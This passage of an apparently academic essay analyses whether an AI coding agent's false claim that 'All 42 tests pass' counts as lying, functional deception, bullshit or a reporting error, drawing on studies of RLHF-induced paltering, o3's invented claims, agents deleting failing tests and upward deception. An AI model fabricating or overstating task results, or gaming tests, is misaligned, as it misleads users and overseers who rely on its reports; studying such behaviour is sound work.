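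Taylor and Bergen use a third sense of benefit, in which a false statement benefits a model if it helps to achieve the goal in the prompt. They tested 18 models in games where two players each choose A or B and the combination determines their points. The model chose first, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. A model could therefore pick A and write that it had picked B, which is a false report of its own action. The researchers ran each condition 144 times per model and never told the models to deceive.

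Taylor and Bergen compared a competitive game, in which fooling the other player wins points, with a cooperative game and one in which every outcome was worth nothing. In another condition, the other player had already chosen, so the message could not change anything. Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more often when it could benefit them. By Taylor and Bergen's definition, only the misreports that could benefit the model were deceptive.

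By this standard, the false test report is a poor example of deception. The programmer asked the agent to run the tests and report the results, and a made-up result does not achieve that. It would help with some other goal, such as getting the software approved by the end of the day, but the prompt set no such goal. The case for functional deception therefore has to rest on training or selection.

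### The definitions applied to the four variants

OpenAI's definition is the quickest to apply. In A the tool returned an error, and in C the agent never called it, so both reports misrepresent what the agent did. In D the report also misrepresents the agent's reasoning, in which it stated that the tests could not run. B is less clear, because the agent made the call and got "ok" back. Still, the report implies that the agent saw 42 results, and the definition makes no exception for an agent that misread the reply.

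Under Park and colleagues' definition, a single transcript of A, B or C is not enough to show deception. One would need to know whether the agent regularly reports success when a test tool fails, and whether something such as higher scores explains the habit. Even B could be part of a deceptive pattern if the agent had learned to read every ambiguous reply as good news because optimistic reports scored well in training. Evidence from other cases matters less for D. GPT-4 once got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have a vision disability, and Park and colleagues count this as strategic deception. An agent that writes down a plan to report test passes it never obtained looks similar.

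All four variants easily satisfy Chen and colleagues' first two conditions, since the programmer acts reasonably on the report and approval of the work is at least a potential gain. Whether a variant counts as functional deception therefore depends on the third condition, and the results match those for lying. D is the clearest case, A and C remain doubtful, and B does not qualify if the agent took "ok" for a pass, because the agent then shares the programmer's false belief.

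The three marks are more useful for C, because one can check them by running the agent many times. If the agent skips the tests and claims to have run them about equally often regardless of what it stands to gain, the behaviour lacks the first mark and looks like a fault. If the agent does this mainly when nobody will look at the log, there is a good case for calling the behaviour functional deception, whether or not the agent has beliefs.

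### The objection that behaviour cannot separate deception from error

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026, work in progress), Thormann argues that definitions based on behaviour alone cannot reliably tell deception from error. Thormann mainly criticises the accounts of two philosophers, Christian Tarsney and Leonard Dung. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung holds that a system can deceive if it causes false beliefs because those beliefs serve its goals. For Dung, having a goal means only that the goal helps to predict the system's behaviour. Thormann acknowledges that neither philosopher meant to define strategic deception, but argues that their accounts could not easily be extended to it.

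In Thormann's main example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He mocks her for not knowing the days of the week, so she shows him the phone, and he believes her. Mary has moved John away from what he would believe if fully informed, and his false belief serves her goal of not being mocked. Under both accounts, this would count as deception, even though Mary has only made a mistake.

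In a parallel example, suppose there is no seahorse emoji, but many forum posts in a language model's training data say there is. The model represents this as true in the same way as it represents Paris as the capital of France. It tells a user that the emoji exists and, when asked for a source, links to one of the posts. This convinces the user, and convincing users earns good feedback. Thormann does not regard this as strategic deception, because the answer matches the model's own representation of the facts. Variant B has the same structure if the agent took "ok" to mean that the tests had passed.

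Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hold in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an agent without beliefs "can't really mislead". They distinguish strategic deception from reflexive deception, which Thormann compares to an opossum playing dead whenever it is frightened. A chatbot's flattery may be reflexive in this way if training simply punished the chatbot for contradicting people.

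### Generalized beliefs and desires

Thormann's alternative keeps the structure of the traditional definition of deception but replaces belief and desire with less demanding states. A *generalized belief* and a *generalized desire* are states that together cause behaviour. A system with the belief that *p* and the desire that *q* does what would tend to bring about *q* if *p* were true. The two states must also be separable, so that changing either one while keeping the other the same leads to different behaviour.

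A system can qualify without consciousness or a mind. A thermostat barely qualifies. It has one state for the measured temperature and another for the target, either can change without the other, and together they determine whether the heating comes on. An animal's warning call does not qualify if the same stimulus always triggers the same response, because then a single state both registers the predator and prompts the flight.

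On this account, a system strategically deceives someone if its behaviour causes them to believe a false claim, it has the generalized belief that the claim is false, and its behaviour results from a generalized desire that they believe the claim and a generalized belief that the behaviour will make them believe it. This rules out the thermostat, which has no states about what anyone believes. It also rules out Mary and the model with the seahorse emoji.

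It probably rules out many fabricated reports as well. In A, the agent may represent the error and still write "All 42 tests pass" only because coding sessions usually end with such a sentence, in which case the programmer's beliefs play no part. In C, the agent may not represent the missing call at all. D is the best candidate, but the plan there is to *say* that the tests passed, and one would still need to show that the agent says so in order to be believed. Thormann cites research in which probes could decode a story character's beliefs from a model's activations, but concedes that nobody has established whether models represent how their own answers affect readers and use that representation to choose what to write.

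Thormann argues that this narrower category matters most for safety, because a system that tracks what its audience believes can adjust its deception to each person. Tarsney points out that a system able to talk people into harmful decisions is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but argues that a capacity for strategic deception is a better sign of such a system than a tendency to make misleading statements. Tarsney is right about the programmer who releases broken software, because the harm is the same whatever caused the false report. But whoever repairs the agent needs to know whether it misread the tool's reply or learned to report success regardless of the reply, and this can't be determined from the report alone.

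### Whether training history can supply the difference

Artiga and Paternotte's theory can be used to separate error from deception without looking for beliefs. Mary misleads John by showing him the wrong date on her phone, but people show each other the date because doing so usually gives correct information. John's belief would have served her just as well if it had been true, so its falsity does not explain why she acted. Her case therefore counts as error, like that of the capuchin that raises a false alarm by mistake.

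Two agents trained in different ways could write the same false report, "All 42 tests pass." The first agent's graders read the logs and rewarded that sentence only when the tests had passed. If the agent later makes an error and writes the sentence when it is false, a habit whose function is to inform has failed. The second agent's graders saw only the final report, so they believed false claims of success after failed test runs and scored those attempts well. Training reinforced the claims because they misled the graders. The second agent's report is therefore functional deception in the full sense, even if the agent has no idea what it is doing.

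Thormann's account also depends on history. A state counts as a generalized belief or desire only if it has the right function, and Thormann explains function by what designers intended or what proved useful in training. For Artiga and Paternotte, history has to explain the misleading behaviour, while for Thormann it has to explain the internal states that produce that behaviour.

A false report that training never rewarded is a hard case for the theory. Suppose graders caught every false report during training, but after release the agent runs a new test tool, gets an unfamiliar error message and reports 42 passes. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a similar case, in which a sudden mutation makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. They call this "akin to a collective error", since its effect did not cause the misuse to spread. The agent's false report would also be an error, even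 if every copy of the model made it on the same day. If users then rated such reports highly and the developer trained on the ratings, the same sentence would gradually change from an error into deception. This is a strange result for the programmer, who notices no change, but the developer can correctly conclude from it that the feedback has become part of the problem.

The theory looks less plausible if the agent wrote down a plan to deceive, as in D. Few people would call that an error merely because no earlier plan of the kind had succeeded. Artiga and Paternotte don't have to call it one, because in their view an intention can also give an act its function. Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship, for example, deceived those who believed it without any history of selection. But this answer applies to D only if the agent has intentions, or at least something like Thormann's generalized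 desires. Applying the functional view to one-off deception therefore requires answering the same questions that made lying so hard to establish.

It is also unclear how similar a past case has to be. Graders may never have rewarded a false test report, but they may have rewarded confident answers to questions the model could not answer, and the habit could have spread from there. In that case, the false report has a history of reward only if the habit is defined broadly, as sounding certain when uncertain, rather than narrowly, as claiming success after a failed test. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that behaviour new to a task may still reproduce or generalize patterns from the training data or the prompt, so its novelty does not show that the model came up with a deceptive strategy of its own.

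The most realistic history may fit neither description. Suppose that training rewarded "All 42 tests pass" whenever it appeared, because the sentence pleased graders who never checked it. If the agent learned a separate habit for failed runs, that habit exists because it misled the graders. But the agent may have learned a single habit of ending with good news, which earned the same reward whether the news was true or false. The function of that habit would be to win approval, not to inform or misinform, and the report would be closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit than to the firefly's flash.

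## The view that it is bullshit

An agent that reports success at the end of every session, whether or not it succeeded, resembles the bullshitter Harry Frankfurt described in *On Bullshit* (1986). Frankfurt argues that a liar has to think he knows the truth, because he wants to lead people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't need any view about the truth and picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, some of which may be accurate. On this account, "All 42 tests pass" is bullshit if the agent would have written it whatever the test results were.

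### The liar and the bullshitter

One of Frankfurt's examples is a remark by Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. When she was ill, she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. By her account, this disgusted Wittgenstein because she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurdly intolerant but thinks it points to a real fault. In Wittgenstein's eyes, Pascal had described something without trying to get it right, rather than made a mistake, even a careless one.

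Both the liar and the bullshitter pretend to be telling people how things are. The liar hides that he wants them to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides that he doesn't much care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and still be wrong because of how it was made.

The comparison to counterfeiting suits test reports well. If an agent writes "All 42 tests pass" without running the tests, the report is counterfeit even if it happens to be true, and no reader could tell it from one written after a real run.

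Frankfurt also says that a liar inserts one falsehood at a particular point and has to fit it to the truths around it, while a bullshitter is freer and will fake the context as well. o3 kept adding to its story about its prime number, as a bullshitter would. But a determined liar also invents supporting details, so the style of the story doesn't settle whether it was a lie or bullshit.

Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about things they know too little about. Agents are often in this position because they have to write a final report after every task, even when nothing in the transcript shows whether the work succeeded.

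Frankfurt originally contrasted lying with bullshitting, but about two decades later he conceded that a statement can be both. He supposed that advertisers decide what to say without caring whether it is true, and that some of them also know it is false. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, try to define this indifference more precisely. In earlier work they had treated conversation as a shared inquiry in which speakers try to settle one question after another. On this view, a liar steers the inquiry towards a false answer, while a bullshitter is indifferent to the inquiry. Their example is a Fourth of July orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, although she has researched it and firmly believes it is false. She is lying, but she has no interest in settling any question about Washington and would say anything that made her look patriotic.

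In their 2025 paper, Stokke and Fallis explore the idea that speakers are not guided by the truth if they would make the same statement for the same reasons whether or not they believed it. Jerry wants to stay at home, so he turns down a dinner invitation by falsely saying that he is eating with his mother. If that had been true, he would have said it because it was true, which makes him an ordinary liar. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to a customer bound for Chicago, so she says that it always rains there at that time of year. She believes the opposite, but she would have said the same thing to make the sale if she had believed it, so she is both lying and bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis are tentative about this, since one might say that Louise, too, would have had honest reasons for saying it if she had thought it true.

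Half of this test is easy to run on an agent. Researchers can replay the same session with a test tool that returns 42 passes, 39 passes or an error, and see whether the agent's report changes. If it doesn't, the test results don't influence it. The agent's reasons are harder to establish. An agent that writes "All 42 tests pass" after a real success may have written it because of the result, or because coding sessions usually end with such a report.

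### Soft and hard bullshit

Many writers called ChatGPT a bullshitter soon after its release in November 2022. Wyatt's *Output first* traces the recent debate to "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it *hard bullshit* if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and *soft bullshit* otherwise.

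Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to say what is true. If it does have intentions, they reflect what its designers built it to do, which is to continue a text as a person might, and a likely continuation need not be true. Hicks and colleagues agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, although a rock is also indifferent to the truth. They say ChatGPT is different because it produces text that looks like somebody's attempt to say something.

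Hicks and colleagues reject the word "hallucination" because people who hallucinate have an abnormal perception, whereas a language model perceives nothing and produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it says true things. The word "hallucination" also suggests that the remedy is to give the model better inputs. They doubted that this would be enough, since a model connected to a database may use what it retrieves only to write something more convincing. Variant A illustrates this worry, because the tool supplied the fact that mattered and the agent still reported success.

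Hard bullshit requires someone who hides their aim, and Hicks and colleagues consider several candidates. A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT doesn't care whether it is accurate and wants the teacher to think that an attentive person wrote it. The designers made the system seem to care about truth. The model itself may aim to pass for a normal conversational partner, if the function its training gave it counts as an intention. Hicks and colleagues regard this last claim as the most controversial.

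The aim to deceive behind a false test report can't be the user's, because the user is the programmer being misled. It could more plausibly belong to a company that trained its agent to sound as if it had finished. If the aim is the agent's own, it raises the same questions about functions and intentions as functional deception. But a hard bullshitter may mislead the programmer only about whether it is trying to report the test results, whereas a functional deceiver misleads the programmer about the tests themselves.

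### Whether the label belongs to the speaker or the text

Wyatt sets out three objections that Gunkel and Coghlan made to Hicks and colleagues in 2025. First, models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, human bullshitters could care about the truth but don't, whereas it is highly contentious whether a model could care about anything. Third, calling everything a model writes bullshit is too broad, because the label then applies equally to a made-up list of articles and to a report that correctly identifies the flaws in a philosopher's draft.

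Gunkel and Coghlan conclude that the label "bullshit" should depend on the quality of the text, not on how it was produced. Wyatt turns this into a definition: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The philosopher Florian Cova gives the example of a waiter who serves a tourist sardines in oil after describing the dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence".

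By this definition a false test report is bullshit, because it doesn't help the programmer find out whether the tests pass. But a lie or an honest mistake with the same wording would be bullshit too. "All 42 tests pass" is neither pompous nor vague, and it is an excellent report when it follows a real run. A definition based on the text can therefore separate useful reports from useless ones, but it can't explain how the useless ones arise, which is where the four labels differ.

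The complaint that the charge covers too much is fair, but the charge can be narrowed without giving up Frankfurt's interest in how a statement comes about. Wyatt allows that a more sophisticated account of the process might do this. One way to distinguish between reports is to replay sessions with different test results, because an agent that reports three failures when three tests fail is at least partly guided by the results. Under a standard proposed for machines without minds, a system is bullshitting if it answers a factual question without having assessed the answer for truth. By this standard, the agent in C is bullshitting, but an agent that runs the tests and copies out the result is not.

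Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong comparison for understanding their mistakes. Their argument is a good reason to avoid saying that an agent "doesn't care". It is a weaker objection to the replay test, which only compares what the agent writes after different results.

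The label "bullshit" also doesn't fit everything an agent writes. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, infer that Frankfurt's exact charge, not caring whether what one says is true, doesn't apply to apologies, because an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate. The charge can apply to a test report, which has the form of an assertion, but not to much of what an agent writes around it, such as a promise to run the tests or an apology for having skipped them.

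Easwaran's *Bullshit activities* extends the concept of bullshit from speech to activities in general, which might include writing 42 empty tests so that they pass. Magnus and colleagues consider a similar extension to apologies. An apology implies an account of what went wrong, and the speaker may be indifferent to whether that account is right. They opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, before learning what the question had been. An agent that confesses as soon as a programmer objects may be doing much the same, so its confession is weak evidence that it skipped the tests.

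### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. Their *Bullshit Index* compares what a model claims with an estimate of what it believes. For each statement, *p* is the probability the model places on the statement being true, and *y* is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

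Here μ₁ is the average of *p* over the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average over those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is the correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model selling four phones gives a probability of 0.9 that each of the first two is waterproof and 0.1 that each of the others is. If it tells customers that only the first two are waterproof, then *r* = (0.8 / 0.4) × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0. If it calls one phone from each pair waterproof, the average probability is the same for the phones it calls waterproof and for the others, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1. If it calls only the last two waterproof, *r* is −1 and the index is 0. A consistent liar and an honest speaker therefore get the same score, as Frankfurt's theory requires, but *r* is negative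 for the liar and positive for the honest speaker.

The main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer could see only the prices of three products and asked the assistant about a feature, such as whether a television had a particular kind of screen. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios. The assistant had private information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, showing that it did not, or leaving it unclear whether it did. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that evaluators rate highly. Another language model classified what the assistant had claimed. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

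| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after RLHF | Llama-2-7b before RLHF | Llama-2-7b after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after the training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). A separate measure of how closely the claims followed the assistant's information, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the models uncommitted to reporting the facts more than it confused them about the facts. Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's replies the top rating.

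These changes are striking, and they were measured by comparing plain claims with known facts. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model's claims depend less on the information it has. But the models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered customers instead of carrying out tasks, so the results don't show how often this happens with today's agents.

The study also counted four kinds of misleading talk: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. In the shop, all four became more common after RLHF, with paltering up by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. Paltering also harmed customers' choices nearly twice as much as it had before RLHF. The increases were much smaller, between 7.9% and 9.9%, on a second set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant. Instructing models to reason before answering did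 not help, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%.

The counts are less reliable than the shop results, because a language model did the labelling and human judges barely agreed with one another about the same categories (their agreement score was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Paltering is also hard to explain as indifference to truth. An agent that deletes three failing tests and then reports that all the remaining ones pass has chosen a true statement because the whole truth would look bad, so it has kept track of the truth at least as carefully as a liar would.

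On the second set, the index was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These high values mean little as evidence of indifference, because the test included only scenarios with bad news about the product. If a model always believed the bad news and always disclosed it, its beliefs and claims would vary too little to show a correlation. The index is also undefined for a model that makes the same claim every time, since μ₀ is then the average of an empty set. An agent that ended every session with "All 42 tests pass" would therefore have no score, even though it would be as indifferent to the truth as an agent can be.

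### What the index assumes about belief

Liang and colleagues obtain the value of *p* needed for the index by asking the model a multiple-choice question and taking the probability it assigns to the first word or symbol of its answer. They call this the model's effective belief, and they treat AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. Hicks and colleagues also use the term bullshit, but on nearly opposite grounds, arguing that language models are not designed to represent the world at all.

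If models represent nothing, they have no beliefs for their claims to differ from, and the index only compares two kinds of output. If they do have beliefs, many of the statements that raise the index look like lies. In the "feature absent" condition, the assistant's own information showed that the product lacked the feature, yet after RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed in 67.9% of cases that the product had it. A salesperson who said this with the specifications in front of them would be lying, even if, like Louise, they were also bullshitting.

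Even after the training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature about 30 percentage points less often when the product lacked it than when the product had it, so the model had not become completely indifferent to the truth. Such indifference seems to come in degrees.

One can also treat the index as a measure of behaviour rather than belief: how far a model's statements to customers diverge from its answers to direct questions about the same products. That divergence is worrying, and it may be all that soft bullshit requires. For agents, one could also replace *p* with what the transcript shows, such as whether the tests ran and passed. This would avoid the problem of belief entirely, but the index would no longer distinguish an indifferent agent from one that often misreads its tools, and it was meant to separate honest mistakes from bullshit.

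### Where the label fits the test report

Bullshit describes variant C better than lying does. The transcript contains nothing about the tests, so the agent had no result to hide. Reports on finished coding tasks usually end with a line about passing tests, and the agent supplied one. It may have had no belief about whether the tests ran. According to Stokke and Fallis, Easwaran counts this as bullshitting if the speaker wants people to believe the statement on trust and has no belief about whether it is true. If the speaker doesn't want that, the statement is still soft bullshit. But if the agent wrongly believed that the tests had run, the label doesn't fit.

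Frankfurt's distinction between a careless mistake and not trying matters most for B. If the agent read "ok" as a summary of 42 passes, it made a mistake about evidence it was using. If it would have written the same line after "done", "finished" or a blank reply, it was not using the evidence. The transcript looks the same in both cases, and only rerunning the agent with different tool replies could tell them apart.

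Whether the report in A is bullshit depends on whether the tool's error shaped it. If the agent pastes in the test output after successful runs but replaces it with a confident summary after failed ones, it is adjusting its words to hide the failure, and bullshit is the wrong label. If it writes the same paragraph after successes and failures, the error was in its context but had no effect on the report, which is what indifference would look like. The agent might still have registered the failure, especially if it had tried to repair the tool. It would then resemble the orator, who knows that the cherry tree story is false and tells it anyway.

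D fits the label worst. The agent writes down that the tests cannot run and plans its report around that fact, so it is keeping track of the truth, as Frankfurt says a liar must. Whether it is also bullshitting depends on why it would have reported passes after a successful run. If it would have reported them because it had seen them, it is like Jerry. If it would have reported them only because that closes the task, it is like Louise, and it is both lying and bullshitting.

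### Careful code and careless reports

Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of particular statements, but need not be indifferent to everything else. An agent could therefore attend closely to how software behaves while finding and fixing a difficult bug, and still be indifferent to whether its report of the work is true. People are often careful about one thing and not another. A carpenter, for example, may measure every joint twice and then tick every box on the safety form without looking.

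DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that human raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers to admissions of uncertainty, so training rewards the appearance of reliability. DeVilling calls the result "structural indifference" and describes it as bullshit without a bullshitter, since it requires no beliefs or intentions. The argument is too general for agents, because a grader that runs an agent's code rewards code that works. But that grader may never read the final report, and another that reads only the report may reward whatever sounds finished. The same agent could then learn to be guided by the facts when it writes code and by the reader's approval when it writes its report.

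So even if training can make models track the truth, as Gunkel and Coghlan argue, their reports can still be bullshit. The real coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied are consistent with this split between work and report, since the agents often overstated their success after genuine edits and passing checks. But overconfidence about the work would produce the same pattern.

The division is also unlikely to stay clear, because an agent reads its own messages. After an imaginary payment confirmation, the travel agent in Baek and colleagues' study went on to make real calendar entries. Frankfurt worried that people who bullshit too much may lose the habit of attending to how things are. An agent can go wrong faster, because its unsupported statement becomes part of the text it uses to work out its next step.

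## The view that it is a reporting error and nothing more

Calling a false report a lie, functional deception or bullshit makes a claim about how it came about. Many researchers who measure false reports avoid such claims. They compare what the agent reported with what happened and count the mismatches. A stronger version of this view holds that a false report is a wrong output and nothing more, and that talk of lying adds a motive that software doesn't have.

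### Three neutral definitions

Smyth and colleagues identify overclaiming by comparing an agent's report with its transcript. When an agent had not opened every file in a review, they classed its report as an *overclaim* if it said the review was complete, an *omission* if it didn't mention the gap, and an *admission* if it disclosed the gap. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output, so an agent that merely skimmed the files did not count as overclaiming.

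Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares an AI agent's report with the state of the system it was supposed to change. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this. Advani calls such a mismatch *false success*. Some of the data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state against the correct one. Advani sorted the failed attempts by the wording of the agent's last message, counting "has been processed" as a claim of success and "I cannot" as an honest admission. Human labels for 200 of these attempts matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

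An attempt that reaches the right final state can't be a false success, even if the agent misreports how it got there. Advani contrasts false success with "corrupt success", Cao and colleagues' term for attempts that reach the right state improperly, for example by skipping a required check or making up a communication.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define *completion unfaithfulness* as failing to complete a task as required while reporting that it is complete. The requirements include any source the user specifies, so if a user asks for a figure from a particular file and the agent guesses it or takes it from somewhere else, the report is unfaithful unless the agent discloses this.

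| Definition | What one compares the report with | Can it apply if the result is right anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | The agent's transcript | Yes |
| False success | The final state of the database or other system | No |
| Completion unfaithfulness | The user's instruction and the transcript | Yes |

### One inequality with two names

Xu and colleagues adapted their definition from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, who use a function Φ that gives 1 for a successful task and 0 for a failed one. One can apply it to the agent's final report *R* or to its transcript *τ*, in each case against the user's goal *g*. Guo and colleagues say that *agentic upward deception* occurs when

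Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Both values are either 0 or 1, so this happens only when the task looks successful in the report but unsuccessful in the transcript. Xu and colleagues write the same inequality the other way round, with separate symbols for the two judgements. They reused the earlier study's tasks, in which tools were broken or files were missing. The two groups therefore agree about which reports to count, though they disagree about what to call them.

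The word "upward" comes from research on organizations, where subordinates sometimes hide bad news from their superiors. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because it implies an intention, which they think nobody can infer from transcripts alone. Guo and colleagues don't claim an intention either. They suggest that agents may treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch and carry on as if the tool had worked. But they also write that the agent "exploits the user's limited observability", which goes well beyond what the inequality establishes. The inequality doesn't establish functional deception, because it includes neither a benefit to the agent nor a history of reward.

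In the running example, *g* is to run the 42 tests and report the results, and *R* is "All 42 tests pass." The report scores 1 in all four variants. The transcript scores 0 in A, C and D because no successful run took place, and the inequality therefore holds. In B, the transcript's score depends on the judge. A lenient judge might take "ok" as evidence of a completed run and score the transcript 1, in which case the report would be faithful. A strict judge would score it 0, because nothing the tool returned supports 42 passes.

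An agent that wrote "The test tool returned an error, so I could not run the tests" would score 0 on both sides and be faithful. The same is true of an agent that said that it could not run the tests but that, having read the code, it expected them to pass. If the tests ran and the agent reported that they had not, the inequality would point the other way. Xu and colleagues leave such understated reports aside.

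Whether a report counts as a false success depends on what the checking program examines. If it checks only whether the software works, and the software does work, none of the four reports is a false success. If it looks for a saved file of test results, reports A, C and D are false successes.

### The case for a neutral label

Two engineers who disagree about whether language models have beliefs can still agree that, in A, the tool returned an error and the agent reported success. They don't need a theory of machine belief to count such reports, compare models or check whether a change to the software reduced the number.

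Some companies already use neutral terms. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had earlier classed o3's false claims about its actions as deception.

Measurement is a little harder than the inequality makes it look. In Xu and colleagues' failure tasks, the restricted tools guaranteed that the transcript scored 0, so the annotators only had to judge the report. In ordinary work somebody has to judge both, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a language model and human coders often disagreed about what the logs supported. But anyone with the logs can inspect the evidence behind these disagreements, which is an advantage over disagreements about what the agent believed.

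A neutral label also makes people less likely to see motives where there are none. Advani studied agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as email and shopping, where an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished. Someone who saw only their failed attempts might suspect them of hiding their failures, but they wrote the same entry whatever the outcome. Advani left these designs out because their entries were uninformative as self-assessments.

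Pantsar and Fabry argue more generally that comparisons between chatbot mistakes and human minds fail as metaphors. A metaphor helps people understand something, they say, only if the two things are similar enough, their parts correspond workably, and the familiar one is itself clear. "Snakes are just big worms" fails because it leaves out that snakes can kill. They would rather call chatbot mistakes "issues". They think even "error" is misleading, because a system that works by detecting patterns is bound to get some facts wrong.

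This point weakens the comparison with a broken fuel gauge, because a model that writes a false test report may be working just as its training shaped it to. "Reporting error" is still a reasonable name if it means only that the report is wrong, not that some part has broken.

### Confabulation

The closest human comparison is *confabulation*, the clinical term for false accounts that people give sincerely. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, whose memory was impaired by brain damage. He had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When asked how he already had four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. He filled the gaps in his memory with whatever seemed plausible given what he knew, without trying to deceive anyone.

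o3's story about its prime number developed in much the same way, with one false claim defending another. o3 also had no access to its earlier reasoning, just as Henry had no reliable memory of his marriage.

Some patients report actions they did not take. People with *anosognosia for hemiplegia* are paralysed on one side of the body and unaware of it. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports that they sometimes claim to have made movements when they have not. Another review, *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, describes such patients as having "false beliefs of movement". *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* notes that confabulating patients may also act on their stories. The travel agent in Baek and colleagues' study did the same with its calendar entries.

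Healthy people also confabulate. Bortolotti discusses an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the rightmost pair but explained their choice by features such as softness or colour. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation as ungrounded rather than false, because an ungrounded answer can be true by accident. For example, an agent that reports "All 42 tests pass" without running them may happen to be right.

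The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses "confabulation" for false content that an AI system presents confidently, including content that conflicts with its input. This definition covers a report of success after an error message, and it doesn't require the system to be sincere. A footnote mentions complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software, though "confabulation", a term for symptoms in brain-damaged patients, seems open to the same complaint. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for wrong answers that persist no matter what one changes when running the model. By that standard, a false test report that disappears when the programmer rewords the request is not a confabulation.

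The clinical term "confabulation" isn't neutral. Bortolotti writes that people who report what they know to be untrue are lying or deceiving, not confabulating. Saying that an agent confabulates in this sense therefore implies that it believes its report, which is as much a claim about its mind as saying that it lies. The comparison also works poorly for A, where the agent, unlike Henry, still has access to the relevant facts.

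### What the neutral label leaves out

If a strict judge scores B, the inequality gives the same result for B as for D. Yet in B the agent may have misread an ambiguous reply, while in D it wrote down a plan to report passes it never obtained. The difference matters to a programmer deciding whether to give the agent another task, because an agent that misread "ok" will probably report correctly when the tool returns a clear error, but an agent that planned a false report may not.

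Xu and colleagues define a transcript to include the model's reasoning text at every step, so the plan in D is part of the record. This weakens a reply they could make, that a transcript doesn't reveal intentions. The plan may not have produced the report, which is a good reason to investigate it, but the inequality discards it. The inequality also discards much else. For example, an agent that ran 41 of the 42 tests gets the same score as one that ran none.

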